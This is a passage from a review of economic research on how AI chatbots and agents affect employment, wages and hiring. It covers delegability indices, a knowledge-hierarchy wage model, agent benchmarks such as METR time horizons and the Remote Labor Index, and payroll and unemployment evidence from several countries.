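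Hochstein also lists how many hours employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week: 12 in marketing, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so engineers and researchers can use this much output only if they leave most of it unread, as workers do with the middle steps of an AI chain. Managing agents grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in a year, and the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings.

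Evidence on quality is more limited. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), describes a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code, and their colleagues deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. However, the engineers chose when to adopt agents, so the more productive ones may have started earlier. People can also reverse only the mistakes they notice.

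Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires between early 2025 and 2026, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. Hiring managers put more weight on judgement and the ability to work without supervision, and less on technical knowledge. When AI greatly improved the output of performance engineers, who make software run faster, one employee said "it basically overnight changed what we were looking for." That is consistent with a threshold, but a single remark isn't enough to show that one existed.

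The junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, but the number of juniors may have grown. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), notes that Anthropic tripled in size within a year and that its technical jobs grew. If technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors doubled. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

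Anthropic benefits from the study's finding that agents outwork staff six to one, because it sells the agents and investors expected it to list on the stock market soon after the study came out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), researchers who spoke to the *Guardian* questioned the study's motives and framing. Anthropic's employees also have unusually good access to its models and are strongly encouraged to use them, so few other firms would see changes this large yet.

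### Fifty-eight customers

In November, Anthropic published 66 interviews with people at 58 US companies that use Claude. *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026; not Microsoft's Copilot study of the same title) found few layoffs but less hiring. Interviewees said the most valuable uses of AI often required the company to reorganise roles around it, as both the O-ring and the chain models predict.

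*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but that interviewees at only two of them mentioned anyone losing their job. Most of the companies that cut back on hiring planned to expand with roughly the same workforce. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who quit. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that contractors, especially those abroad, felt the effects first. Counts of layoffs, or of a company's own employees, could therefore miss much of the early effect.

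The interviewers chose companies for variety, so the shares don't describe the whole economy. All 58 had bought the product, and companies that had tried it and stopped using it were presumably less likely to take part. Interviewees may also find it easier to tell a supplier about slower hiring than about dismissals.

Some of the companies deliberately moved people to work that AI could not do. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, quotes a description of this as moving jobs toward tasks "that AI can't yet accomplish". How long this protects workers depends on how long AI remains unable to do those tasks. One company in Neely's account used an agent for checking, the only step that the chain model always leaves to a person. The agent checked documents against the company's approval rules, and the company then cut the number of reviewers it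 planned to hire by more than 90%.

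## 2025 to 2026: agents, autonomy and delegation

The best-known exposure scores are based on whether AI can halve the time a task takes. This test assumes that a person still does the task and that AI makes her faster, so it makes little sense when one agent prepares a document and another checks it. For agents, the relevant test is whether a person can hand the task over.

A task can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño note that AI speeds up writing a radiologist's report, but a licensed radiologist must still read the images and sign. Bank reconciliation is their example of the reverse. A chatbot saved little time on it, but an agent with access to both records can do all of it.

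The difference matters for pay as well as for measurement, because a system that does the clerk's work also competes with her.

### Workers who ask and solvers who answer

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) gives the fullest economic model of this difference. It builds on the economist Luis Garicano's idea that a firm exists partly to save experts' time. Less knowledgeable people, called workers, do the ordinary jobs and pass the ones they can't do to a more knowledgeable person, called a solver.

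Each person has knowledge z between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems she can solve alone. Every job contains one problem, and a solved problem is worth 1. A worker who is stuck can ask a solver. Each question uses up a fraction h of the time a job takes, whether or not the solver knows the answer. Workers ask about the share 1 − z of their problems, so one solver has time for

n(z) = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

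workers. If h is one half and the workers can solve three-quarters of their problems, a solver can look after eight of them. Knowledge is tacit in this model because a solver can't write down instructions in advance and has to deal with each case as it comes.

Firms compete until they make no profit, so a solver with knowledge s earns whatever her team produces beyond the workers' wages:

w(s) = n(z) × (s − w(z)).

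AI then arrives as a very large number of identical agents, which can all solve the same share of problems. An autonomous agent can do jobs itself or answer people's questions, while an adviser can only answer questions.

Autonomy raises the price of using AI. There are more AI advisers than people need, so some sit idle and the rest cost nothing. An autonomous agent can always work alone instead, so nobody will rent one out for less than it could produce that way. An agent that solves 85% of problems by itself costs 0.85, even when a firm wants it only for advice.

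The table shows the model's solution for the values Ide and Talamàs use in their charts. Knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and h is one half. Basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems and advanced AI 85%.

| Person's knowledge | Wage without AI | Basic AI, adviser only | Basic AI, autonomous | Advanced AI, adviser only | Advanced AI, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
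| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.48 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| **Average wage** | **0.69** | **0.70** | **0.76** | **0.87** | **0.71** |

Advisers help the least knowledgeable people most. With a free adviser that solves 85% of problems, a person who knows nothing produces 0.85 and keeps all of it. The most knowledgeable people lose a little or a lot, because the adviser provides for free the help they used to sell.

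Autonomous AI helps the most knowledgeable people. Someone who can solve every problem can supervise about three and a half basic agents. Each agent produces 1 unit of output with her help and costs 0.425, which leaves her with 2.00. When autonomous AI is basic, the least knowledgeable people lose because agents compete with them for ordinary jobs and the best problem solvers leave to supervise agents. The solver whom the least knowledgeable worker can ask for help could handle 76% of problems before AI, but only 53% afterwards.

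### How the winners change as AI improves

Basic autonomous AI moves people from ordinary work into solving. In the example, it expands the group of solvers from the top 24% of people to the top 47%. Advanced autonomous AI shrinks that group to the top 15%, because agents answer many of the questions.

The least knowledgeable people start to gain from autonomous AI once it can solve about 71% of problems, because its advice is then good enough to make up for the competition from it. People whose knowledge is close to the AI's always lose. A person with a knowledge level of 0.85 earns 48% more with basic AI than she did before AI, but 15% less than she did before AI once it matches her knowledge. Her wage can therefore rise through several generations of AI and then fall, much as wages do in Autor and Thompson's model when machines reach an occupation's hardest task.

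The same AI can be basic in one country and advanced in another, because people need more knowledge to become solvers where the population knows more or communicates more easily. An agent that replaces ordinary workers in a rich economy might therefore replace solvers in a poorer one.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, total output is always higher when AI is autonomous, because spare agents can work alone while spare advisers do nothing. They conclude that governments deciding how much autonomy to allow must choose between output and equality. In their example with advanced AI, the highest wage is 1.5 times the lowest if AI can only advise, and 4.7 times if it is autonomous.

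The AI's autonomy affects the average wage as well as inequality between workers. With advanced AI, the average wage is 0.71 if the AI is autonomous and 0.87 if it can only advise, although autonomous AI produces more. The extra output goes to whoever owns the computers. With basic AI, the average wage is higher when the AI is autonomous, so higher output comes with lower average wages only as AI gets better.

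Ide and Talamàs also assume that there is always more work than people and agents together can do. If there were so many agents that work ran out, everyone who knew less than the AI would be unemployed.

### Is the model too simple?

Ide and Talamàs use the model to explain conflicting evidence. The early trials, in which weaker workers gained most, all tested AI that advised people. In job advertisements, by contrast, Berger and colleagues found fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones after the release of ChatGPT, which looks like the effect of basic autonomous AI. But ChatGPT could hardly do a job alone in 2023, so the advertisements are weak evidence about autonomy. Ide and Talamàs's point about the trials is sounder, because a trial in which people kept the task and took advice can't show what happens when an agent does the task instead.

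Autor calls the model formally elegant but "profoundly reductive / impoverished", and doubts its relevance. One good reason to agree is that the model puts all knowledge on a single scale, so anyone who can solve a hard problem can solve every easier one. But language models can fail at easy tasks after succeeding at hard ones. An agent may explain a difficult tax rule and then pay staff twice, so its supervisor can't just wait for the hard cases.

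The model also holds each person's knowledge fixed. Autor suggests that the choice between advisers and independent agents may matter mostly because it affects what people learn. He describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months after. The study had no comparison clinics, so other changes could explain the fall. If AI did cause it, an adviser that helps weaker workers today may leave them less able to work alone later.

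The model is therefore more useful for explaining why autonomy could reverse the results of the chatbot trials than for predicting anyone's wage. It also doesn't identify which jobs contain work that people can delegate, so researchers have had to measure that separately.

### Rating how much an agent can finish

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño published the Agent Delegability Index in October 2026. Two Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, rated all 18,796 O*NET tasks by what agents available that month could do with them:

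- Level 0: an agent can't do or speed up any substantial part.
- Level 1: a person does the task, with AI helping at each step.
- Level 2: an agent does substantial parts from a stated goal, but a person still does an essential step or checks the work before anyone uses it.
- Level 3: an agent finishes the task, and the person only assigns it and accepts the result.

The models also recorded which of four barriers applied to a task: it needs a body, it needs a legally accountable person, it depends on personal trust, or it depends on systems and places an agent can't normally reach.

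An occupation's score is

delegability = Σ (w × D),

where w is the task's importance multiplied by its frequency, scaled so that the weights add up to one. D is 1 at level 2 or 3 and 0 otherwise. A stricter version sets D to 1 only at level 3. Suppose a clerk's weights are 0.3 for posting entries (level 3), 0.3 for matching the ledger to the bank statement (level 2), 0.2 for letters (level 2), 0.1 for telephone calls (level 1) and 0.1 for trips to the bank (level 0). Her job is 80% delegable and 30% fully delegable.

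Weighting by employment in 146 countries, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño find that 35.2% of the world's work is at least partly delegable to AI agents and 2.5% is fully delegable. The share that is at least partly delegable is 48.7% in high-income countries and 22.5% in low-income ones, where more people farm, build and carry things. The researchers describe these figures as shares of task time, but the weights don't include how long a task takes, and a partly delegable task counts in full. When they counted only the share of each task that an agent could take over, the world figure was 29.5%.

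Full delegation was most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. Shorter tasks are often part of a conversation or a physical job, and longer ones usually include a decision or approval that keeps them at level 2. The models estimated both the task times and the levels.

The choice of rater affects the index more than any of the weights do. Sonnet's ratings alone give a world figure of 35.3%, and Haiku's give 51.4%. The index uses the lower rating when the two disagree, so its figure stays close to Sonnet's. Sonnet also rated 38% of a test sample at level 2 or above under neutral instructions, and 57% when the instructions described Sonnet as a coding agent with tools.

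One of the two researchers also led a group that rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' ratings. The group mostly agreed with the models about which tasks were more delegable, but was more willing to judge that AI could finish a task without anyone checking the work. It put 50 tasks at level 3, and the models put 42 of those at level 2. The 2.5% figure therefore depends heavily on how strictly raters judge whether the work needs checking.

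Direct tests don't suggest that the models were too strict everywhere. The models rated 35.5% of the work of bookkeepers and similar accounting staff as fully delegable, but in the accounting test by Benchek and colleagues, agents almost never completed a task perfectly in every attempt. That standard is harsh and the tasks were long, but an employer who stops checking the books needs nearly that level of reliability.

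### Instructions people have written for agents

Lee and colleagues built the Agentic Adoption Index from the agent instructions, known as skills, that people publish on GitHub. The index relies on what people have already tried to delegate rather than on raters. From 3.8 million files, they removed duplicates, files unrelated to work and files with too little text, which left 887,568.

Lee and colleagues then measured how similar each skill's description is in meaning to each O*NET task, much as Autor and Thompson matched old and new tasks. Similarity is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated. An occupation's score is

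adoption = Σ (w × average similarity to all skills),

where w is the task's importance. Scores run from 0.04 for oral surgeons to 0.19 for computer programmers. Management analysts and technical writers are also near the top, and roofers and dental hygienists near the bottom. The score rises with pay in occupations that need a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with pay in those that need a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether highly paid experts are unable to write down what they do or prefer not to.

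Lee and colleagues compared the index with Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates of automation risk. They divided occupations into a high and a low half by adoption score and measured the overlap between the high half and the high-risk group with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of occupations in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The result was 0.33. They read this as a sharp difference between the two, but chance would produce the same figure. If each group contains half of all occupations and the two are unrelated, a quarter of occupations are in both and three-quarters are in at least one. The 2013 estimates are therefore almost no help in predicting where people are building agents, but agents are not going mainly to the jobs that looked safe.

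Averaging over every skill can also rank tasks misleadingly. If 1% of the files match a payroll task at 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the average is 0.06. A vague task such as "coordinate activities with other departments" might score 0.15 against nearly every file and rank far higher, even though nobody has built an agent for it. Counting the files that closely match each task would be a better guide to delegation.

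Publishing a set of instructions shows that somebody wanted an agent to do a task, but not that the agent succeeded or that anyone still uses the instructions. Results from a separate marketplace with about 53,000 skills were similar, so the findings are less likely to reflect a peculiarity of GitHub.

### Exposure multiplied by an adoption curve

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, try to estimate when agents will affect jobs. They argue that agents threaten whole occupations because they also do the coordinating that used to hold a person's tasks together. Their Agentic Task Exposure score is

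exposure = Σ (w × capability × coverage × V).

Capability is an estimate of how well AI does the task, based mainly on test results for the abilities the occupation needs. Coverage starts at 1 and falls when the task's description contains certain words. "Negotiate" cuts it by 25%, for example, and "diagnose" by 30%. V is the share of adoption a region has reached by a given year,

V = L / (1 + e^(−k × (year − t₀))),

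an S-shaped curve with a ceiling L, a speed k and a midpoint t₀.

For San Francisco, Gupta and Kumar assume a ceiling of 0.92, a speed of 0.85 and a midpoint in early 2024, so V is 0.84 in 2027. Their assumptions for New York give 0.50. A bookkeeping clerk scores 0.41 in San Francisco that year, so the same clerk would score 0.25 in New York. Gupta and Kumar call a score of 0.35 or more moderate risk, so the clerk reaches that level in San Francisco but not in New York, entirely because of the assumed curves.

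Their main result is that 93.2% of 236 occupations in finance, law, health care, sales and office work pass a risk score of 0.35 in San Francisco by 2030. None reaches 0.65, the threshold for high risk. Changing only the assumed speed of adoption moves the share passing 0.35 in 2027 from 2.5% to 87.3%. A curve fitted to job advertisements that mention AI gave a speed of 0.13, about a sixth of the one they chose, though such advertisements measure demand for AI workers rather than use of agents.

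The keyword rules also produce odd rankings. Judges tie with credit analysts for the highest score, partly because "sentence defendants in criminal cases" contains none of the keywords. When Gupta and Kumar tried a longer list of phrases, the share of tasks with a penalty rose from 14% to 25%. They say their scores are an upper limit on displacement. The scores had no detectable relationship with changes in employment between 2023 and 2024.

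This is the weakest of the three measures. Lowering a score when a person has to coordinate the work is reasonable, but word lists are a poor way to find such tasks. The headline figure is a scenario for how fast firms adopt AI, and the O*NET data add little to it.

### The same ranking, a deeper effect

| | Agent Delegability Index | Agentic Adoption Index | Agentic Task Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
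| What it estimates | How much of a task agents could do in October 2026 | How closely tasks resemble published skills | AI's ability, reduced by keywords and an adoption curve |
| Data | Two language models' ratings | 887,568 skill files | Test results, word lists and assumed adoption |
| Main result | 35.2% of the world's work partly delegable, 2.5% fully | No connection with the 2013 automation risks | 93.2% of 236 occupations at moderate risk in San Francisco by 2030 |
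| Rank correlation with the 2023 exposure ratings | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

The last row suggests that agents will affect much the same jobs as chatbots. Before rating the tasks, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño registered a prediction that their ratings would have an ordinary correlation of between 0.40 and 0.80 with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. They wrote that anything above 0.80 would mean their index added little. The result was 0.93, so the old scores account for about 86% of the variation in the new ones. They concluded that the index does not contribute a new ranking of occupations.

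Some of the agreement probably comes from the large gap between desk jobs and manual jobs, which any measure of exposure to software would show. Two indices could both show that gap and still rank accountants and lawyers differently. Both indices also use ratings from language models. But a planner who wants to know which occupations agents will reach can use the 2023 scores nearly as well as the new ones. The correlation with what people were using Claude for is only 0.69, so the scores are a weaker guide to where people already use AI.

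The new index shows how far AI can go within jobs that score alike on the older measures. Thirteen of its 433 occupational groups, including the four in this table, are already 100% delegable on the main measure, but the share that agents could finish differs more than tenfold.

| Occupational group | At least partly delegable | Fully delegable |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and proof-reading clerks | 100% | 67.7% |
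| Accounting associate professionals | 100% | 35.5% |
| Payroll clerks | 100% | 16.1% |
| Database designers and administrators | 100% | 6.4% |

Clerical workers have by far the largest share of fully delegable work of any broad group. Managers have slightly more partly delegable work than clerical workers (82% against 78%) but very little that an agent could finish. The old routine jobs therefore rank highest again, but only at level 3.

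Tacit knowledge no longer seems to be the main reason. The models marked 45% of professionals' work as needing an accountable person, compared with 11% of clerical work, and marked trust as a barrier in half of professionals' work, compared with 18% of clerical work. In offices, the most common barrier was access, which a firm can remove by giving an agent a login. Accountability often depends on the law and changes more slowly, so the gap in depth between clerks and professionals could widen even if AI became equally good at both jobs.

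### How long a task an agent can finish

If autonomy mainly changes depth, the most useful evidence comes from giving agents whole pieces of work and seeing how many they complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, does this with software tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It orders the tasks by how long they take a human expert, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

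METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for other success rates. The longest task that a model is predicted to complete with probability p is

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the horizon at 50%, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is eight hours. If β is 1, the horizon is two hours at 80% reliability and 25 minutes at 95%. If β is one half, it is 30 minutes at 80% and little more than a minute at 95%. A headline of "eight hours" can therefore describe a system that an employer would trust with only a few minutes of unchecked work. This may be part of the reason why the Delegability Index put so few long tasks at level 3.

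The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, though METR warns that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the set contains. The newest estimates are the least certain. METR timed people on only five of the set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, published on the forum LessWrong, argues that METR's task set needs many more tasks of between 16 hours and five days, or it will no longer separate strong models. It also objects that METR doesn't test Claude Code and Codex, the products in which programmers use these models. If those products work better than METR's own set-up, METR's results understate what agents do in practice.

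METR's time horizons have a larger limit as evidence for a theory of jobs. METR measures them on self-contained software tasks where success can be recognised. A month-end close that takes eight hours may involve six colleagues and a missing receipt, and we can infer little from a time horizon about how an agent would handle either.

### Office work and whole freelance projects

GDPval, which Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, covers more of the economy. Models produce the kinds of documents, spreadsheets and presentations that people in 44 occupations make at work. Experienced professionals compare each result with one made by a person, without knowing which is which. This comparison is close to what an employer wants to know, but the model receives a complete brief with the files attached. Much of a professional's job is finding out what the client wants, noticing that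 a file is missing and revising the work after a complaint. A model could also win most comparisons and still make a serious mistake in the ones it loses.

The Remote Labor Index uses whole projects from the freelance market. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports 240 projects in 23 fields, including software, architecture, data analysis and video animation, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each.

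In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index*, an agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects in which evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good. *Remote Labor Index* reported a best rate of 2.5% at launch, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates to October 2025. By July 2026 the best rate was 16.1%.

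| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

That is about 39 of 240 projects, an increase from six over nine months. Fable 5's rate was nearly twice that of the next best model. Unless its successes all came from the shortest projects, length alone does not explain why people hold back from delegating work.

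The projects are all digital and self-contained, with no colleagues or long-standing clients, so the rate doesn't apply to jobs in general. Many are in design, animation and other visual fields, which are a small part of office employment. A project that is nine-tenths right also counts as a failure, although a freelancer might need only an hour to finish it.

Whether a given rate makes delegation worthwhile depends on how long the work takes to check. Suppose a freelancer gives an agent a 25-hour project, spends two hours on the instructions and the checking, and does the whole project herself if the agent fails. If p is the agent's success rate, her expected time is

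2 + (1 − p) × 25 hours.

At a 2.5% success rate, she would spend 26.4 hours, more than if she did the project herself. At 16.1%, she would spend 23.0 hours. Delegation saves her time once the agent succeeds more than 8% of the time, but it doesn't halve her time until the agent succeeds 58% of the time. Between those rates, the halving test would count the project as unexposed even though delegating it would save her time. If she needed five hours to check the work, she would need a success rate of 20% to break even, and she would lose time even with the best agent of July 2026.

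## 2022 to 2026: testing the measures against jobs and wages

None of the frameworks came with a dated forecast for the years after ChatGPT, but each has implications that employment records can check.

Under the routine theory, clerks should have kept losing jobs while programmers, analysts and other problem-solvers gained them. Exposure scores imply that programming, writing and office work would change most, but not in which direction, though many readers took a high score as a warning of job losses. Under complementarity, exposed jobs should shrink where people add little to what AI can do and grow where they add a lot. In the autonomy model of Ide and Talamàs, chatbots that only advise should have helped beginners. Once agents that work alone became useful, in about 2025, they should have hurt beginners and helped the experts who supervise them, at least until agents became very good.

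### The payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for the United States. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million workers. The main sample follows a fixed set of firms, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sort occupations into five groups by their 2023 exposure ratings, then track how many people of each age work in each group.

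Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of jobs, so there is no sign of general job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the same two exposed groups grew by about 10%.

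Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16% fall in their November 2025 version, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 19%. The 16% came from comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hit the whole firm in a given month, such as a lost contract. The 19% does not remove these effects. On the newer measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four points over the next eleven months. The within-firm estimates have become less secure since Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations. They still point to a decline among young workers, but their precision depends on which firms are included.

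The gap comes from hiring. Departures of young people, whether they quit or lost their jobs, fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations, while hiring of young people fell further in the most exposed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records to distinguish occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to Claude from those where they mostly collaborate with it. The table shows the change in employment associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of use, holding the other kind and total use constant.

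| Age | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6%* |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0%* |
| 35–40 | −1.4%* | +0.4%* |
| 41–49 | −0.8%* | +2.4% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

With more recent Claude data, the figure for automation at ages 22 to 25 is −8.4%. The automation label therefore predicts employment surprisingly well, given that it only describes who carries out the steps. The result is limited by its data, because Claude's users are disproportionately programmers.

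The age pattern may arise because young workers mostly bring codified knowledge, the kind that schools and textbooks teach, while older workers also have tacit knowledge from experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on both. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations where codified knowledge mattered more, and older people's grew faster in occupations where tacit knowledge mattered more. Only the result for tacit knowledge holds when they account for how many graduates an occupation employs, so the result for codified knowledge may only reflect a poor market for graduates. If the pattern is real, Polanyi's paradox still protects workers whose knowledge nobody has written down, but not others.

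Base pay differed little with exposure to AI. Among people who stayed with one employer, it grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Young recruits' starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Wages may also be slow to adjust, or AI may be removing difficult tasks from some jobs and easy ones from others, which would push pay in opposite directions in Autor and Thompson's framework.

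### Did the trouble start before ChatGPT?

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker was claiming benefits, for 22 broad occupational groups in each state. That chance is normally 20% to 80% lower in AI-exposed occupations than in others. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and disappeared in some later quarters. The risk in exposed occupations then levelled off, even as AI improved and spread.

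They found a similar pattern in 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier graduates to start in the most exposed jobs, and this gap also appeared before ChatGPT's release. These graduates were less likely to start in well-paid jobs too, which suggests that the whole market for graduates had weakened.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. People claim unemployment insurance after losing a job, and new graduates often cannot claim it. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners and keeping their current staff, as the payroll records indicate, claims should stay flat. The LinkedIn evidence does cover hiring and is harder to dismiss, but its data on job starts end in December 2024.

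Frank and colleagues list four forces already at work in 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. Job postings for software developers peaked early in the year, as technology firms ended their rapid pandemic hiring. A tax change required firms to deduct software development costs over five years instead of all at once. Remote work was also changing which jobs suited beginners.

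Their strongest evidence concerns interest rates. Exposure has a large effect after ChatGPT's release if they leave rates out, but no significant additional effect once they allow higher rates to affect exposed occupations differently. However, rates rose in the same period as AI use, so a statistical model has little information to separate the two effects.

The payroll study gives a partial answer. The table compares employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with that in the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026, at firms in ADP's records since 2018.

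| What the estimate holds constant | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 points |
| How often advertisements offer remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points |
| Interest rates, advertised remote work and graduates together | −8.0 points* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

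The interest-rate row is limited evidence that rates don't explain the gap, because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. The timing is better evidence, because the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and even as they fell.

Over-hiring also explains only part of the decline. Exposed occupations did boom in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They had lost that gain by November 2022 and have since fallen about 17 points further, whereas a correction should have stopped once the gain was gone. The estimates are nearly the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms, which also counts against the tax change as an explanation.

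The role of remote work is harder to settle. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that accounting for it greatly weakens the link between exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll records and found that exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new recruits. The two studies used different data, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role. Remote work and AI exposure also overlap, since work that consists of files and messages suits both remote staff and language models. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) makes this connection for France and reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations there.

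Education is the most serious alternative explanation, because accounting for it halves the gap. It may be that all graduates have had a bad few years, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted their studies, and that exposure scores mostly pick out graduate jobs. Or AI may replace the knowledge that universities teach, in which case holding education constant removes some of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. No occupation in their least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so they have few low-exposure jobs with similar education levels to compare with the exposed ones.

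There is evidence for each reading. In occupations with few graduates, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed jobs, and the split extended to workers up to 30. A general slump for graduates cannot explain that. But Frank and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses had covered more work that language models can do got their first jobs faster than other graduates. The advantage was small, and the study had no syllabuses later than 2017, but if AI had made that knowledge worthless, we would expect these graduates to have taken longer.

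AI probably had little to do with the downturn of 2022, but the widening gap between the most and least exposed young workers in 2025 and 2026 is harder to explain without it. The size of the gap nationwide is uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, ADP's payroll records show a gap of 13.2 points, while the American Community Survey, a large official survey, shows 2.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services (23.1 points in the payroll records and 21.3 in the survey), but not on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing faster than the rest. The Census Bureau's new population weights account for some of the difference. The firms in ADP's data are also larger than average, and some young people may have found work in small firms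 outside the sample.

### Denmark, France and Canada

An exposure score measures what AI could do in an occupation, not which firms use it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) identified users in Denmark by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, across 11 exposed occupations including accountants and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after chatbots arrived.

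Estimates for Denmark two years after ChatGPT's release ruled out average effects of chatbots on earnings or hours larger than 2%. The effects were also close to zero for daily users and for people who reported large productivity gains. Early-career employment in exposed occupations did fall, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut early-career jobs no more than other workplaces did.

This is the best evidence that chatbots did not cause the decline, but it has two limits. The records end in December 2024, before agents were in wide use. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also cannot detect a change that affects both, such as if all employers hired less because they expected AI to improve.

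Work inside these firms did change. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing AI output, compared with 8% where employers did not. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. The chatbots may not have caused these moves, since ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change occupation.

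In France, *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts also ended, and firms that use AI intensively have about as many employees as other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop in hiring at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Because fewer people also left, this does not mean there are 75,000 fewer jobs.

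According to Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), employment in the programming industry began to fall about two years ago in both France and the United States, apparently at the expense of young entrants, while the value of the industry's output kept rising. High interest rates or a collapse in demand would normally reduce both employment and output. This pattern looks more like a gain in productivity, though firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic could also produce more with fewer.

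Canada has the weakest signs of an effect. Employment there grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI or complementarity with it. That counts against a simple reading of the complementarity score, under which exposed jobs with low complementarity should have shrunk. Growth was slower for younger and less educated employees. Banque du Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* also finds little sign of a large effect, but some signs that certain people are finding it harder to get work in the most exposed occupations.

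### Beginners and senior staff

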